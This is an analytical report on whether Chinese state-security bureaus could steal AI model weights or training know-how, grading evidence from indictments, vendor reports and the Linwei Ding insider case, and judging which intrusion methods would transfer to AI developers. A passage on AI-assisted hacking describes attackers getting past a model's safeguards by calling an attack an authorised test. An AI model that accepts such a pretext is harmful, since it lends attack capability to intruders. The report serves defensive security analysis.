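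The Hubei case has a grade-one link to the MSS, but only Google connects these Gemini users to APT31, and it has not published enough for outsiders to check. The overall link from these users to the MSS therefore gets grade three. The evidence for APT41 is weaker, since Google calls the connection "likely" and the group's link to the MSS is only grade three.

As of February 2026, Google had not seen any government-backed group gain a breakthrough capability from AI. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about SweetSpecter in 2024. This evidence suggests that hackers had little reason to steal a model when they could download an open-weight one. But both assessments predate the restricted models that worry China's minister of state security.

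### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

As of December 2025, there was no publicly documented and confirmed case of model weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of advanced AI. The report mentions other security breaches at leading AI companies, such as an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The lack of confirmed cases does not rule out weight thefts that went unnoticed or were not made public.

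Google's September 2026 report complicates this finding. *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, an article on the Japanese technology news site ITmedia, describes a break-in at an unnamed healthcare organisation. The hackers took company data, drug research, AI research data and the organisation's own AI models, then demanded a ransom and threatened to publish everything. Stealing a trained model normally means taking its weights, although the article does not explicitly mention them.

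Another group of extortionists stole source code, prompts, model scripts and passwords or other secrets from a company that generates media with AI. This company resembles a frontier developer more closely than the healthcare organisation does, and the stolen material included some of the know-how a rival would want. But the hackers in both cases wanted money, and Google does not link either theft to China.

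If Google's account is accurate, hackers have stolen at least one proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation. That makes theft of weights from a frontier developer somewhat more plausible, though a healthcare organisation probably guards its models less closely than a frontier developer does. In a passage quoted in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, Google lists model weights among the "high-value targets for espionage, extortion, and resource theft". Its published examples support the claim about extortion, but none involves a spy taking weights.

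There still appears to be no public report of hackers taking model weights from a frontier developer, and no indictment accusing a bureau of trying. American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with taking AI trade secrets, but he was an insider, an engineer at Google. The word "theft" in CNN's headline refers to distillation.

### The evidence graded

In the table below, "below three" means that the source blames China, or people in China, without naming the MSS. The cases with the best evidence that hackers wanted AI assets have the weakest links to the MSS. Among the nine sets of charges, the Virginia machine learning laboratory is the only AI victim with a grade-one link to the MSS, and prosecutors do not allege that the hackers took anything from it.

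| Case | Period | Link to the MSS | Were AI assets the aim? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to OpenAI's staff (SweetSpecter) | May 2024 | Below three; "suspected China-based" | Probably; inferred from the choice of targets | Failed, according to OpenAI |
| CrowdStrike's five Chinese groups | Apr 2025–Mar 2026 | Below three; no agency named | Possibly; inferred mainly from Chinese policy | Intrusions at technology companies; no stolen AI asset described |
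| UNC6508 | Sept 2023–Nov 2025 | Below three; "state-sponsored" | Yes, as one subject among six | Stole emails and passwords from research institutions |
| GTG-1002 | Reported Nov 2025 | Below three; "Chinese-backed" | No; the hackers used Claude as a tool | A few successful break-ins at other companies |
| APT31 and APT41 using Gemini | Late 2025 | Three | No; the hackers used Gemini as a tool | Google disabled the accounts |
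| Extortion of a healthcare organisation | Apr–June 2026 | None | Yes, for ransom | Models and AI research data stolen |
| Extortion of an AI media company | Apr–June 2026 | None | Yes, for ransom | Source code, prompts and model scripts stolen |

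## Which of the bureaus' ways into a network would work against an AI developer?

Nobody has publicly shown that a bureau's hackers broke into a frontier AI developer, so the best evidence of whether they could is how they got into other organisations. Each of their methods relied on a weakness in the victim, such as a server without the latest security fix or a supplier with too much access. A method should work against an AI developer to the extent that the developer has the same weakness.

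Most of the methods would first give an intruder access to ordinary systems, such as email, shared documents and code. These systems contain much of a developer's knowledge of how to train models. The model weights are usually on other machines, and the intruder would need to take further steps to reach them.

### Entry through suppliers

The best-documented example is the Tianjin hackers' campaign against managed service providers, which began in about 2014. The Justice Department describes three steps. The hackers first broke into a provider and installed malware disguised as ordinary system files, which let them watch its computers and collect passwords. They then used administrators' passwords to move around the provider's network and into its clients' networks, where they could take over computers without malware on them. Finally, they packed the data they wanted into encrypted archives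 and moved it through other computers belonging to the provider or its clients before sending it to their own.

The method worked because one administrator's password could open many clients' networks. The last step also exploited the clients' trust in the provider, since a client that checked where its data was going might have seen it go to the company that managed its computers, which would not have looked suspicious.

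In 2018, according to the Justice Department, the Hubei hackers also targeted a Norwegian managed service provider and Norwegian government officials after several leaders of Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement were nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize. The hackers may have wanted to use the provider to reach its customers, though prosecutors do not say so.

In March 2025 Microsoft reported that Hafnium, which it now calls Silk Typhoon, had started to get into networks through common IT products such as remote management tools and cloud applications, as summarised in the American Hospital Association's *H-ISAC TLP White Threat Bulletin* (2025). The group had stolen passwords and API keys, which are codes that programs use to identify themselves to one another. CPO Magazine's *Microsoft Warns About Chinese Hackers Silk Typhoon Using IT Supply Chain Attacks* says these were associated with cloud application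 providers, cloud data companies and systems that control administrators' access, and that the group used them to reach those companies' customers. *Microsoft Silk Typhoon Threat Intelligence* (2025), a notice from the Western Australian government's security centre (WA SOC), says the group also targeted managed service providers and remote monitoring companies. Prosecutors have linked Hafnium's hacking in 2020 and 2021 to the Shanghai bureau, but any link between the bureau and this later activity depends on Microsoft's judgement that the same group was responsible.

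Security Magazine's *A Chinese espionage group is targeting the IT supply chain* notes that Microsoft had not seen the group attack Microsoft's cloud services directly. That limit matters because many AI developers train and run their models on machines rented from large cloud companies. But in 2023 a group based in China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read mailboxes that Microsoft hosted for American government departments, though Microsoft did not tie that group to the MSS.

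A frontier developer is unlikely to let one outside company run its whole network, as many clients of managed service providers do. It has many other suppliers, though, and a thief could get something different from each. Data vendors, who write and grade training examples, know which skills the developer is trying to teach its models. Outside evaluators may have access to a model before its release, which would let a thief use or distil it but not copy its weights. Services that store a developer's code, documents and internal messages hold training know-how. The cloud host may hold the weights, but it is probably the best defended of these suppliers.

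Criminals have already used suppliers to attack organisations that work with AI. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a group called TeamPCP, or UNC6780, was targeting AI environments and the software components they depend on. The group then tried to move from the AI software into the rest of the victim's network. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it published altered versions of components on public libraries such as PyPI and npm, from which programmers download code. It also collected login details for AI tools and sold them to other criminals.

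Google does not link UNC6780 to China, but expects others to copy the group's methods. Chinese contractors could also buy what such groups steal. The NSA says QTFY, a Chinese hacking group that the US government exposed in August 2026, traded malware and attack code within networks of freelance hackers.

A developer can limit the damage by giving each supplier access only to what it needs and by using keys that soon expire. But it cannot inspect every supplier's network, and it cannot easily do without suppliers. Breaking in through a supplier should therefore work well against a developer, at least for the parts of its business that outsiders can already access.

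### Newly found flaws

The Guangdong hackers mostly got in through flaws that were already public. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Li and Dong exploited weaknesses in web server software, tools for building web applications, and collaboration software. Some of the flaws were so new that many users had not yet installed the fix. The two men also looked for insecure default settings in common programs. These methods depend on the victim being slow to install fixes or careless about settings, and a well-run AI developer should be neither.

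A zero-day is different because the victim has no fix to install. The Guangdong officer gave Li one only after Li's own attempts had failed. This single case suggests that the bureau saved zero-days for targets that resisted ordinary methods. Saving them makes sense because a zero-day loses much of its value once a defender notices it and the software's maker fixes the flaw. A frontier developer would be a difficult target with a lot worth taking, so a bureau might use one against it.

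Hafnium's attack on Microsoft Exchange in early 2021 used zero-days on a much larger scale. The flaws were in internet-connected email servers that organisations ran themselves. Many young technology companies instead have their email hosted by a large cloud provider, so this attack would have been of little use against them.

The group has since found other ways in. SC Media, a security news site, reports that Silk Typhoon targeted several zero-days in 2024. In January 2025 it exploited one in Ivanti Pulse Connect, a product that employees use to reach their company's network from outside. The flaw let hackers run commands on the device without logging in. Microsoft discovered the attacks, and Ivanti soon issued a fix.

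Products of this type are called edge devices because they sit between a company's network and the internet. Google Cloud expected Chinese groups to target them aggressively in 2026 and to keep using zero-days. They are attractive targets because they must accept connections from strangers, and many cannot run the monitoring software that protects laptops and servers. An AI developer with staff in several cities needs some way to connect them. Since quick repairs help only after somebody has found the flaw, the developer can also reduce the danger by having few such devices and by making sure that a hacker who controls one cannot reach anything valuable.

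### China's rule on reporting flaws

A bureau can find zero-days itself or buy them, and it may also learn of them from other parts of the Chinese state. A regulation in force since September 2021 requires companies that provide network products in China to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Fixing a flaw often takes longer than that, so officials may know about it while customers are still exposed.

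The rule alone doesn't show that any MSS bureau sees the reports, because they go to the industry ministry. Older but better evidence about the MSS comes from the Chinese National Vulnerability Database, a public list of flaws that the MSS's 13th Bureau runs through the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Recorded Future found that the database published some flaws late. After reporting this, it found that somebody had changed the original publication dates of more than 200 entries.

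The usual explanation is that the MSS held back useful flaws while it decided whether hackers could exploit them, and then tried to hide the delay. Officials might also alter dates to hide ordinary slowness. Either way, an intelligence service runs the database and so sees its contents before the public does. Recorded Future also identified the Evaluation Center's Guangdong branch as a client of Boyusec, the company behind the hacking group APT3, though this does not show that the branch passed any flaws to Boyusec.

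The two best-known zero-day cases came before the rule, so it cannot explain them. In July 2020, prosecutors described the Guangdong officer's gift to Li, and the Exchange attacks took place in early 2021. Investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any bureau's break-in to a company's report under the rule.

An AI developer would be exposed mainly through products it buys. The rule does not cover training software that an American company writes for its own use, but it may well cover the network equipment and server software it buys from suppliers with customers in China. AI could also increase the number of flaws that officials hear about. The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* (2026) mentions concern in the United States that the record of software flaws kept by Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is shared with state databases. This is so far only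 a concern, but a model that finds many flaws would make any such arrangement more valuable to the MSS.

### Deceiving individuals

The Hainan hackers usually started with an email. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they created online profiles for invented people and sent links to websites whose addresses closely resembled those of real companies. They also wrote from hijacked accounts, including the Hawaii laboratory director's. Checking addresses would catch the false websites but not a message from a colleague's real account.

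This approach suits the AI industry, where people often hear from strangers about papers, jobs and joint projects. Stan (2026) reports in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that a group aligned with China posed as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal AI policy experts' logins. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* describes what seems to be the same campaign. It names the group as TA419 and says the group had been writing to specialists at think tanks, universities and law firms since at least April 2025.

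The victims in that campaign were policy experts who didn't work for the developers, and the hackers used Anthropic's name to lure them. The hackers knew the field well enough to invent a plausible pretext, but the campaign doesn't show that a developer's own engineers would believe one. The emails to OpenAI's staff in 2024 apparently failed.

AI also makes phishing messages more convincing. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned in February 2026 that language models remove the awkward grammar that used to expose phishing emails, and can keep up a believable conversation until the victim trusts the sender. It found that the Chinese group Temp.HEX had used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed information on individuals, including people in Pakistan, and had included similar targets in a campaign shortly afterwards. A list of AI researchers would be easier to compile, because many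 publish papers under their own names.

The Hubei hackers' tracking emails required less of the recipient, who only had to open one. Prosecutors say the hackers used what they learned to plan more direct attacks, including on home routers. They sent the emails to personal as well as professional addresses, and in some cases to the spouses of senators and of senior White House and Justice Department officials.

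Home networks are attractive targets because an employer doesn't control the equipment there. But prosecutors do not say how often the hackers got from a home router into an employer's network, so the allegation is better evidence of what the group was prepared to try than of what it achieved. The hackers did get into some victims' email accounts, cloud storage and telephone call records. A researcher's personal accounts might contain notes about work, or private details that a recruiter could use.

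Developers can make stolen passwords much less useful by giving staff physical security keys, small devices that work only with the genuine website, so a look-alike page gets nothing it can use. Company laptops that treat every outside network as hostile would remove much of the benefit of hacking a router. Neither measure protects an employee's family or personal email. Deception should therefore still partly work against a developer, more easily against its staff than against its systems.

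### Stolen credentials

Nearly every method in the record leads to stolen credentials, meaning passwords, keys and anything else that proves identity to a computer. The Hainan group's malware collected administrators' passwords. Once inside a network, Li and Dong installed software to steal credentials. Silk Typhoon tries common passwords on many accounts and looks for passwords that programmers accidentally published on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. UNC6508 got into research institutions' wider networks with logins stolen from REDCap, the survey program, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026).

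A hacker who logs in with stolen credentials looks like the person or program they belong to. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code or a security key, blocks many of these logins. It protects API keys less well, because programs use them without a person present to give the second proof.

That is a particular problem for AI developers because training a model involves many automated programs that fetch data, start jobs on large numbers of machines and save copies of the weights, and each needs permission. An engineer's AI coding assistant may hold keys as well. UNC6780 has hidden malicious files in the folders that such assistants use, where they blend in with a programmer's normal activity.

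A second proof of identity can also fail. In the May 2026 report, Google described a zero-day that let hackers with a valid password skip it in a popular computer administration tool. The hackers were criminals, and Google found the flaw before they could carry out their planned mass attack. It was the first zero-day that Google believed had been developed with AI.

Developers can use keys that expire within hours, limit what each key opens, and search their own code for keys left there by mistake. But a large research organisation that changes its systems every week will still miss some, so stealing keys should work well against an AI developer. How far an intruder could get with a stolen key depends on which systems it opens, and few outsiders know how developers divide that access.

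### Theft of source code

Source code is hard to protect because many people must be able to read it. Li and Dong stole code from software companies, games studios and device makers by getting into each company's network, finding the code and copying it. Prosecutors don't describe any special safeguard that they had to defeat.

An AI developer has the same difficulty. Its engineers need to read and change the code that prepares data and runs training, often from their own computers. The developer can divide the code so that each team sees only its part, but this slows research and makes mistakes harder to find. Weights are easier to restrict, because most employees can do their work by sending questions to a model without copying its weights. So the record is better evidence that a bureau's hackers could steal a developer's code than that they could steal its weights.

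Code can also help hackers reach other companies. The Chengdu 404 hackers allegedly stole code-signing certificates, which software makers use to prove that a program is theirs. A hacker with such a certificate can make malware look like a trusted company's product. AI developers now supply coding tools that run on their customers' computers, so a group with no interest in a developer's models might still break in to reach those customers, as the Tianjin hackers did with service providers.

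### Long stays and disguise

Many of the bureaus' hackers stayed in their victims' systems for a long time or came back later. The Hubei group watched some email accounts for many years. Li and Dong often returned to organisations they had already stolen from, in some cases years later. They hid stolen files in unlikely places, including the recycle bin, and renamed archives to look like pictures.

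UNC6508 hardly needed to be active in its targets' networks, because its system forwarded emails that matched a list of nearly 150 search terms. The list included phone numbers and email addresses of people at the targeted institutions, so somebody had studied these organisations in advance. A similar system at an AI developer could collect messages about a new training method for months.

The Hainan hackers disguised their traffic as normal use of popular services. They used steganography to hide malware and stolen data inside other files on GitHub. They also sent stolen data to their own Dropbox accounts, so that a defender would think an employee was saving work there. The disguise depends on the victim's staff using the same services. An AI developer's engineers may use GitHub all day, and stolen code or research notes would look much like their normal traffic. A frontier model's weights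 are far larger and would be harder to hide in that traffic.

Other groups disguise their location. The US Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers used a network of more than 200,000 hijacked consumer devices. A hacker who connects through someone's home router looks like an ordinary internet user at the router's location. Google found that APT27, the group prosecutors say Yin and Zhou belonged to, had used Gemini to write software that probably manages a relay network of this kind.

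QTFY built a similar product called QTRouter, and QScan, which searches networks for flaws and can exploit them. A Justice Department affidavit, quoted in The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (2026), says the MSS and the Chinese army were the main users of both. The company behind them, Nanjing Xinjiuwei, is a recent example of a contractor that sells tools as well as stolen data. The link to the MSS is grade three because it rests on a government statement made to seize websites rather than on criminal charges, and no bureau is named as the customer.

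This kind of disguise defeats a defender who relies on internet addresses to tell employees from strangers. It is much less useful against a company that allows only laptops it has issued and registered onto its network. Developers can also look for unusual behaviour inside the network, such as an account that reads thousands of documents it has never opened before. Prosecutors say the FBI and network defenders several times stopped Li and Dong when they tried to return. Disguise is therefore likely to work partially, and to work best for small thefts.

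### How AI has changed the methods

Since 2025, Chinese groups have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. In its February 2026 report, Google described UNC795, a Chinese group that consulted Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research. The group also used Gemini to build a tool for finding software flaws, although the model refused to help with forbidden capabilities. By May, Google was describing more ambitious work. Another group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and search for flaws in routers. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents, with little human supervision, to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

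Some hackers also gave a model a collection of more than 85,000 real flaws that a Chinese website had gathered between 2010 and 2016, hoping the examples would teach it to notice mistakes it would otherwise miss. This is a cheap way to improve a tool without stealing anything.

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, drawing on findings by Dream, an Israeli security company. Up to eight AI agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The hackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised test. Dream could not tell which model they had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was behind it. The link to China is only suspected, so the attack is better evidence of AI agents' abilities than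 of any bureau's activity.

Lee also cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, which said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work. More attempts don't necessarily mean more successes, but they give the groups more chances to find a supplier or server that a defender has neglected.

Hackers who run an open model themselves also escape the notice of companies such as Google and Anthropic, which could otherwise close their accounts. UNC6508 is suspected of running such a model inside its victims' cloud systems. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, says that this uses the victims' computing power and reduces outside monitoring. At an AI developer, where thousands of programs run models all day, one more might attract little attention. Gizmodo's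 *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the group is also researching flaws in AI models. This research is the closest thing to a new method in this evidence, but Google gives no sign there that the group has used such a flaw to break into anything.

AI may matter most for the bureaus' contractors, because it could let a bureau get more from freelancers of ordinary skill. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that criminals as well as states are using AI to automate their attacks and attempt more of them. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that hackers were increasingly deploying groups of autonomous AI agents.

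AI also helps defenders. Google uses AI agents to find and fix software flaws, and a frontier developer can use its best model for this before anyone outside has access to it. Its suppliers may have to wait longer. If so, AI will make it harder to break into a developer directly, but breaking in through a supplier will remain comparatively easy.

### What the bureaus have not been shown to do

In none of the nine cases are hackers reported to have defeated dedicated hardware protection, meaning chips or devices designed to keep secrets even from a computer's administrators. Nor are they reported to have broken into a computing cluster that was cut off from the internet and its owner's office network. A developer could use either defence by allowing only protected chips to decrypt its model weights or by keeping the weights on such a cluster.

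Some of the victims sound well defended, but prosecutors do not say that any of these hackers reached a system built to resist a foreign intelligence service. Investigators first discovered Li and Dong's hacking on computers at Hanford, an American nuclear site. The Tianjin hackers stole from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and took the personal details of more than 100,000 members of the US Navy. QTFY's alleged targets included the Federal Reserve and the Senate. But large government organisations have many ordinary computers, and they do not normally keep staff records on their most secret networks.

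This gap may exist because the bureaus tried such systems and failed, or because they found enough of what they wanted in easier places. They may also have succeeded without anyone noticing, or in cases that the American government has kept secret. An AI developer would find failed attempts reassuring and hidden successes alarming, but we can't tell from the public evidence which explanation is right.

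Most of the failed attempts on record were modest. OpenAI's filters stopped an email, and i-Soon messaged an American military intelligence agency without success. Lee reports that QTFY scanned a US election system in June 2026 but did not get in. Ordinary precautions can evidently stop some attempts, but none of these examples shows how a developer would fare against a bureau that kept trying for years with zero-days and several suppliers.

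The table rates how likely each method is to get hackers into a developer's ordinary systems, or keep them there. "High" means a developer probably has the weakness and cannot easily remove it, and "partial" means good defences would remove much of the weakness. The last row covers the further step of reaching well-protected weights.

| Method | Strength of evidence | Likely transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
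| Entry through suppliers | Strong; detailed allegations in the Tianjin case, and later findings by Microsoft | High | Developers rely on many outside companies whose networks they cannot inspect |
| Published flaws | Strong; the Guangdong hackers' main way in | Partial | Quick repairs and few exposed systems remove most of the opportunity |
| Zero-days | Strong; Guangdong, Hubei and Shanghai cases | Partial | No fix exists at first, but separating systems limits what a hacker can reach |
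| Flaws learned from China's reporting rule | Indirect; the MSS runs a flaw database, but no break-in has a public link to the rule | Unknown | Developers buy products the rule may cover, but it is unclear what the bureaus receive |
| False identities and look-alike websites | Strong; the Hainan case, and a recent campaign against AI policy experts | Partial | AI staff are easy to identify and approach, but security keys defeat false login pages |
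| Attacks on homes and families | Moderate; alleged in the Hubei case, with few results described | Partial | Employers do not control home equipment, but can keep it from opening company systems |
| Stolen credentials | Strong; a feature of most cases | High | Training depends on many automated programs that hold keys |
| Theft of source code | Strong on ability, weak on whether a bureau wanted it | High | Many engineers must be able to read the code |
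| Long stays and disguised traffic | Strong; Hainan, Guangdong and Hubei cases | Partial | Small thefts resemble normal work, but large transfers and odd behaviour stand out |
| Defeating isolated clusters or hardware protection | None | Unknown | No public case shows a bureau's hackers trying and either succeeding or failing |

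## Could the bureaus recruit insiders at AI developers?

An employee of an AI developer already has a registered laptop, a security key and good reason to read internal documents, so a bureau that recruited one could get past many of the defences that stop outside hackers. The Jiangsu bureau used both employees and hackers in its campaign against the aviation industry. Prosecutors had to prove part of this account to a jury.

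### The employees in Suzhou

The 2018 indictment names the bureau's two recruits at the French engine manufacturer's Suzhou office. Tian Xi allegedly installed the malware, which Dark Reading identifies as Sakula. The US Department of Justice alleges that Gu Gen, who managed the office's IT infrastructure and security, told the bureau about the company's internal investigation of the hacking. Infosecurity Magazine adds that he allegedly tipped off the officers after foreign police got in touch.

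The trial of Xu Yanjun, a Jiangsu officer, revealed more about the malware. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* says that Xu and his recruits targeted a French employee who often travelled to Suzhou for work. In 2013 Xu told one recruit to plant malware on the employee's work computer, aiming to get into the company's network in France. Xu also gave instructions to destroy the malware and monitored the cover-up. The recruit needed access only to the computer of a colleague who would take it back to France, not to any engine designs.

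### The invitation to lecture

From at least December 2013, Xu also approached experts at leading aviation companies, using aliases, front companies and universities as cover. He typically had someone invite an expert to give a talk at a Chinese university, and paid travel costs and a stipend. While MSS officers took the expert to dinner, Xu and his colleagues hacked or copied the computer left in the hotel room.

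A GE Aviation employee in Cincinnati received such an invitation in March 2017, gave the talk two months later and met Xu. The FBI then took over the correspondence, posing as the employee. In January 2018 Xu asked for information about the "system specification, design process". With GE's help, the FBI sent him a two-page document with a warning about disclosing proprietary information. In February Xu asked for a copy of the file directory on the employee's work computer, which would have helped him choose what to ask for next. On 1 April Xu travelled to Belgium, expecting to meet the employee. He brought cash and photographs of the employee, and police arrested him.

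Xu was after GE's composite engine fan, which the US Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes* says no other company had been able to duplicate. A jury convicted him on all counts on 5 November 2021, and in November 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial.

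The verdict is strong evidence that a bureau officer tried to get trade secrets from a foreign engineer, but weaker evidence that the method works, because the FBI was writing the employee's replies and Xu received only what GE had agreed to send. Prosecutors did not charge the employee, according to FLYING's *Chinese Intel Officer Sentenced to 20 Years for Aviation Espionage*. Gu and Tian have not stood trial.

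The case also helps show who wanted the engine technology. The US Department of Justice says the MSS and China's "aviation entities" fully coordinated the scheme. The department does not name the entities, but its claim is firmer than CrowdStrike's inference that Comac had probably tasked the ministry.

### Which conditions hold at AI developers

The Suzhou operation depended on the target having a local office. The bureau could approach employees in its own province, where it has police powers, and visitors from France brought their computers within its reach. Many frontier AI developers have no office in China, so a bureau could not use this method against them directly. It might still use the method against a supplier with staff in China, such as a hardware maker or a company that prepares training data.

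Travel is harder to rule out, because a developer cannot reasonably stop employees from visiting their parents in China. It can tell them to leave work computers at home, which would prevent the copying in hotel rooms. Xu was also willing to meet in Europe, so he could still have reached an employee who never returned to China.

The academic cover would work at least as well in AI as it did in aviation, because AI researchers are used to hearing from strangers about their work. Choosing whom to approach would also be easier. Xu gave the names of at least nine possible recruits to Ji Chaoqun, a student working as his agent in Chicago, and Ji sent back background reports. Many AI researchers post much of that information on their own web pages.

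Family ties mattered in a separate case involving GE's power business. UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023) reports that Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer in New York State, sent turbine designs to a relative in China. The two men used them to help their own companies, which made turbine parts. A jury convicted Zheng of conspiring to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four counts and could not agree on seven others. He was sentenced to two years in prison. A senior Justice Department official said Zheng had conspired with China's government but did not mention the MSS, so the link to the MSS is below grade three.

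Zheng's relative was a business partner. A bureau might instead threaten an employee's family in China, but the Justice Department described no such threats in its account of Xu's methods, which were invitations, stipends and cash.

What a recruit could take would depend on the job. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a congressional committee that even support staff need some of a developer's trade secrets. An ordinary researcher could therefore take a good deal of training know-how. To get the weights, a bureau would have to recruit one of the few people able to copy them or, as in Suzhou, have an employee with modest access let its hackers in.

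### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented insider theft from a frontier AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he took details of Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units, and of a custom networking component. He also took the software that lets chips communicate and that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer for training AI models. The article's list of what he took does not include model weights.

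Ding began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and at trial they presented over 2,000 pages. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes what he was doing in China in the meantime. A young technology company called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer, and he joined its meetings with investors. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. That November he circulated a document that described his experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his badge so he would appear to be in the office.

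In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. Police arrested him in March 2024. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

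On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned half of that verdict, acquitting Ding of all seven espionage counts but letting the theft convictions stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, plus two years of supervised release. The sentence also included nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, while Ding's lawyers wanted three months of home confinement.

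The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his theft conviction.

### Why the case is not evidence of a bureau's work

The judge decided that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding, when he was copying the files from May 2022 to April 2023, knew or intended that China's government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying there was no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. The judge thought the evidence suggested only that, by late 2023, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

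The later evidence shows that intention clearly enough. Ding's presentations to investors emphasised national policies that favour AI. At the end of 2023 he applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government and said he planned to help China gain internationally competitive computing power, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). If his company had succeeded, China might well have benefited. But a Chinese company is not the Chinese government, and planning to sell to the government does not mean that Ding was acting on its orders.

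Ding's case therefore has no established link to the MSS on the scale used for the hacking cases. Mahmood told Congress in April 2026, before the partial acquittal, that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had "sparked" the thefts, but nothing in the judge's quoted findings supports that claim.

The appeal could restore the espionage convictions without changing this grade, because the law requires intent to benefit a foreign government, not direction by its intelligence service.

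New American sanctions do not strengthen the link either. On 19 October 2026 the State Department listed Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates for engaging in or benefiting from the theft of trade secrets. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. This dispute is about commercial funding. The department did not need a trial to list the companies. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

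Ding's conduct resembles i-Soon's speculative hacking more than Xu's recruitment of agents. He took the material first and looked for money afterwards, from private investors and then from a public programme. A bureau could learn of such a person through a talent programme and approach him after a theft it had not planned. There is no evidence that this happened to Ding, but because it could happen, a developer's risk depends on more than whether a bureau is likely to recruit its staff.

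Ding was also unusually careless. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had openly advertised Google's technology in China. An employee taking instructions from an intelligence officer would probably be more discreet. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, Google detected and reported the theft, but Ding had been able to upload files for almost a year.

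The Next Web also mentions two cases involving people inside AI hardware suppliers. Taiwanese prosecutors detained an employee of the chip designer Nvidia in a smuggling investigation, and the co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faces charges over exports to China. Both cases concern shipments of equipment, not stolen secrets, and The Next Web does not connect either to the MSS. They suggest that people in China want American computing hardware, but they are not evidence that the bureaus recruit researchers.

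### Suspicion by origin

Mahmood argues that the number of Chinese researchers in American AI is itself a serious risk. He cites a 2022 study by the research group MacroPolo, which found that about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China. He thinks most of them are probably Chinese nationals. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, which he thinks leaves them little choice.

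The figure measures where people studied, not their birthplace or citizenship, and it is not a count of frontier developers' staff. The law applies to every Chinese citizen, so a developer cannot use it to identify the few who might spy. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 380 of them educated in China, and a bureau has recruited two of those 380. If the developer suspected all 380, it would be wrong about 378. Suspecting them would also not have protected the French employee in the Suzhou case, whose computer the bureau attacked without recruiting the employee.

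The Justice Department already tried focusing on China when it launched its China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage. It charged dozens of professors and professionals but later dropped some of the cases, and The Wire China describes the prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin as mostly failures. The department closed the programme in February 2022 amid criticism that it was biased, though some of its cases, including Zheng's, ended in conviction. Ding also alleged bias in his case, claiming that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but the judge rejected the claim in June 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

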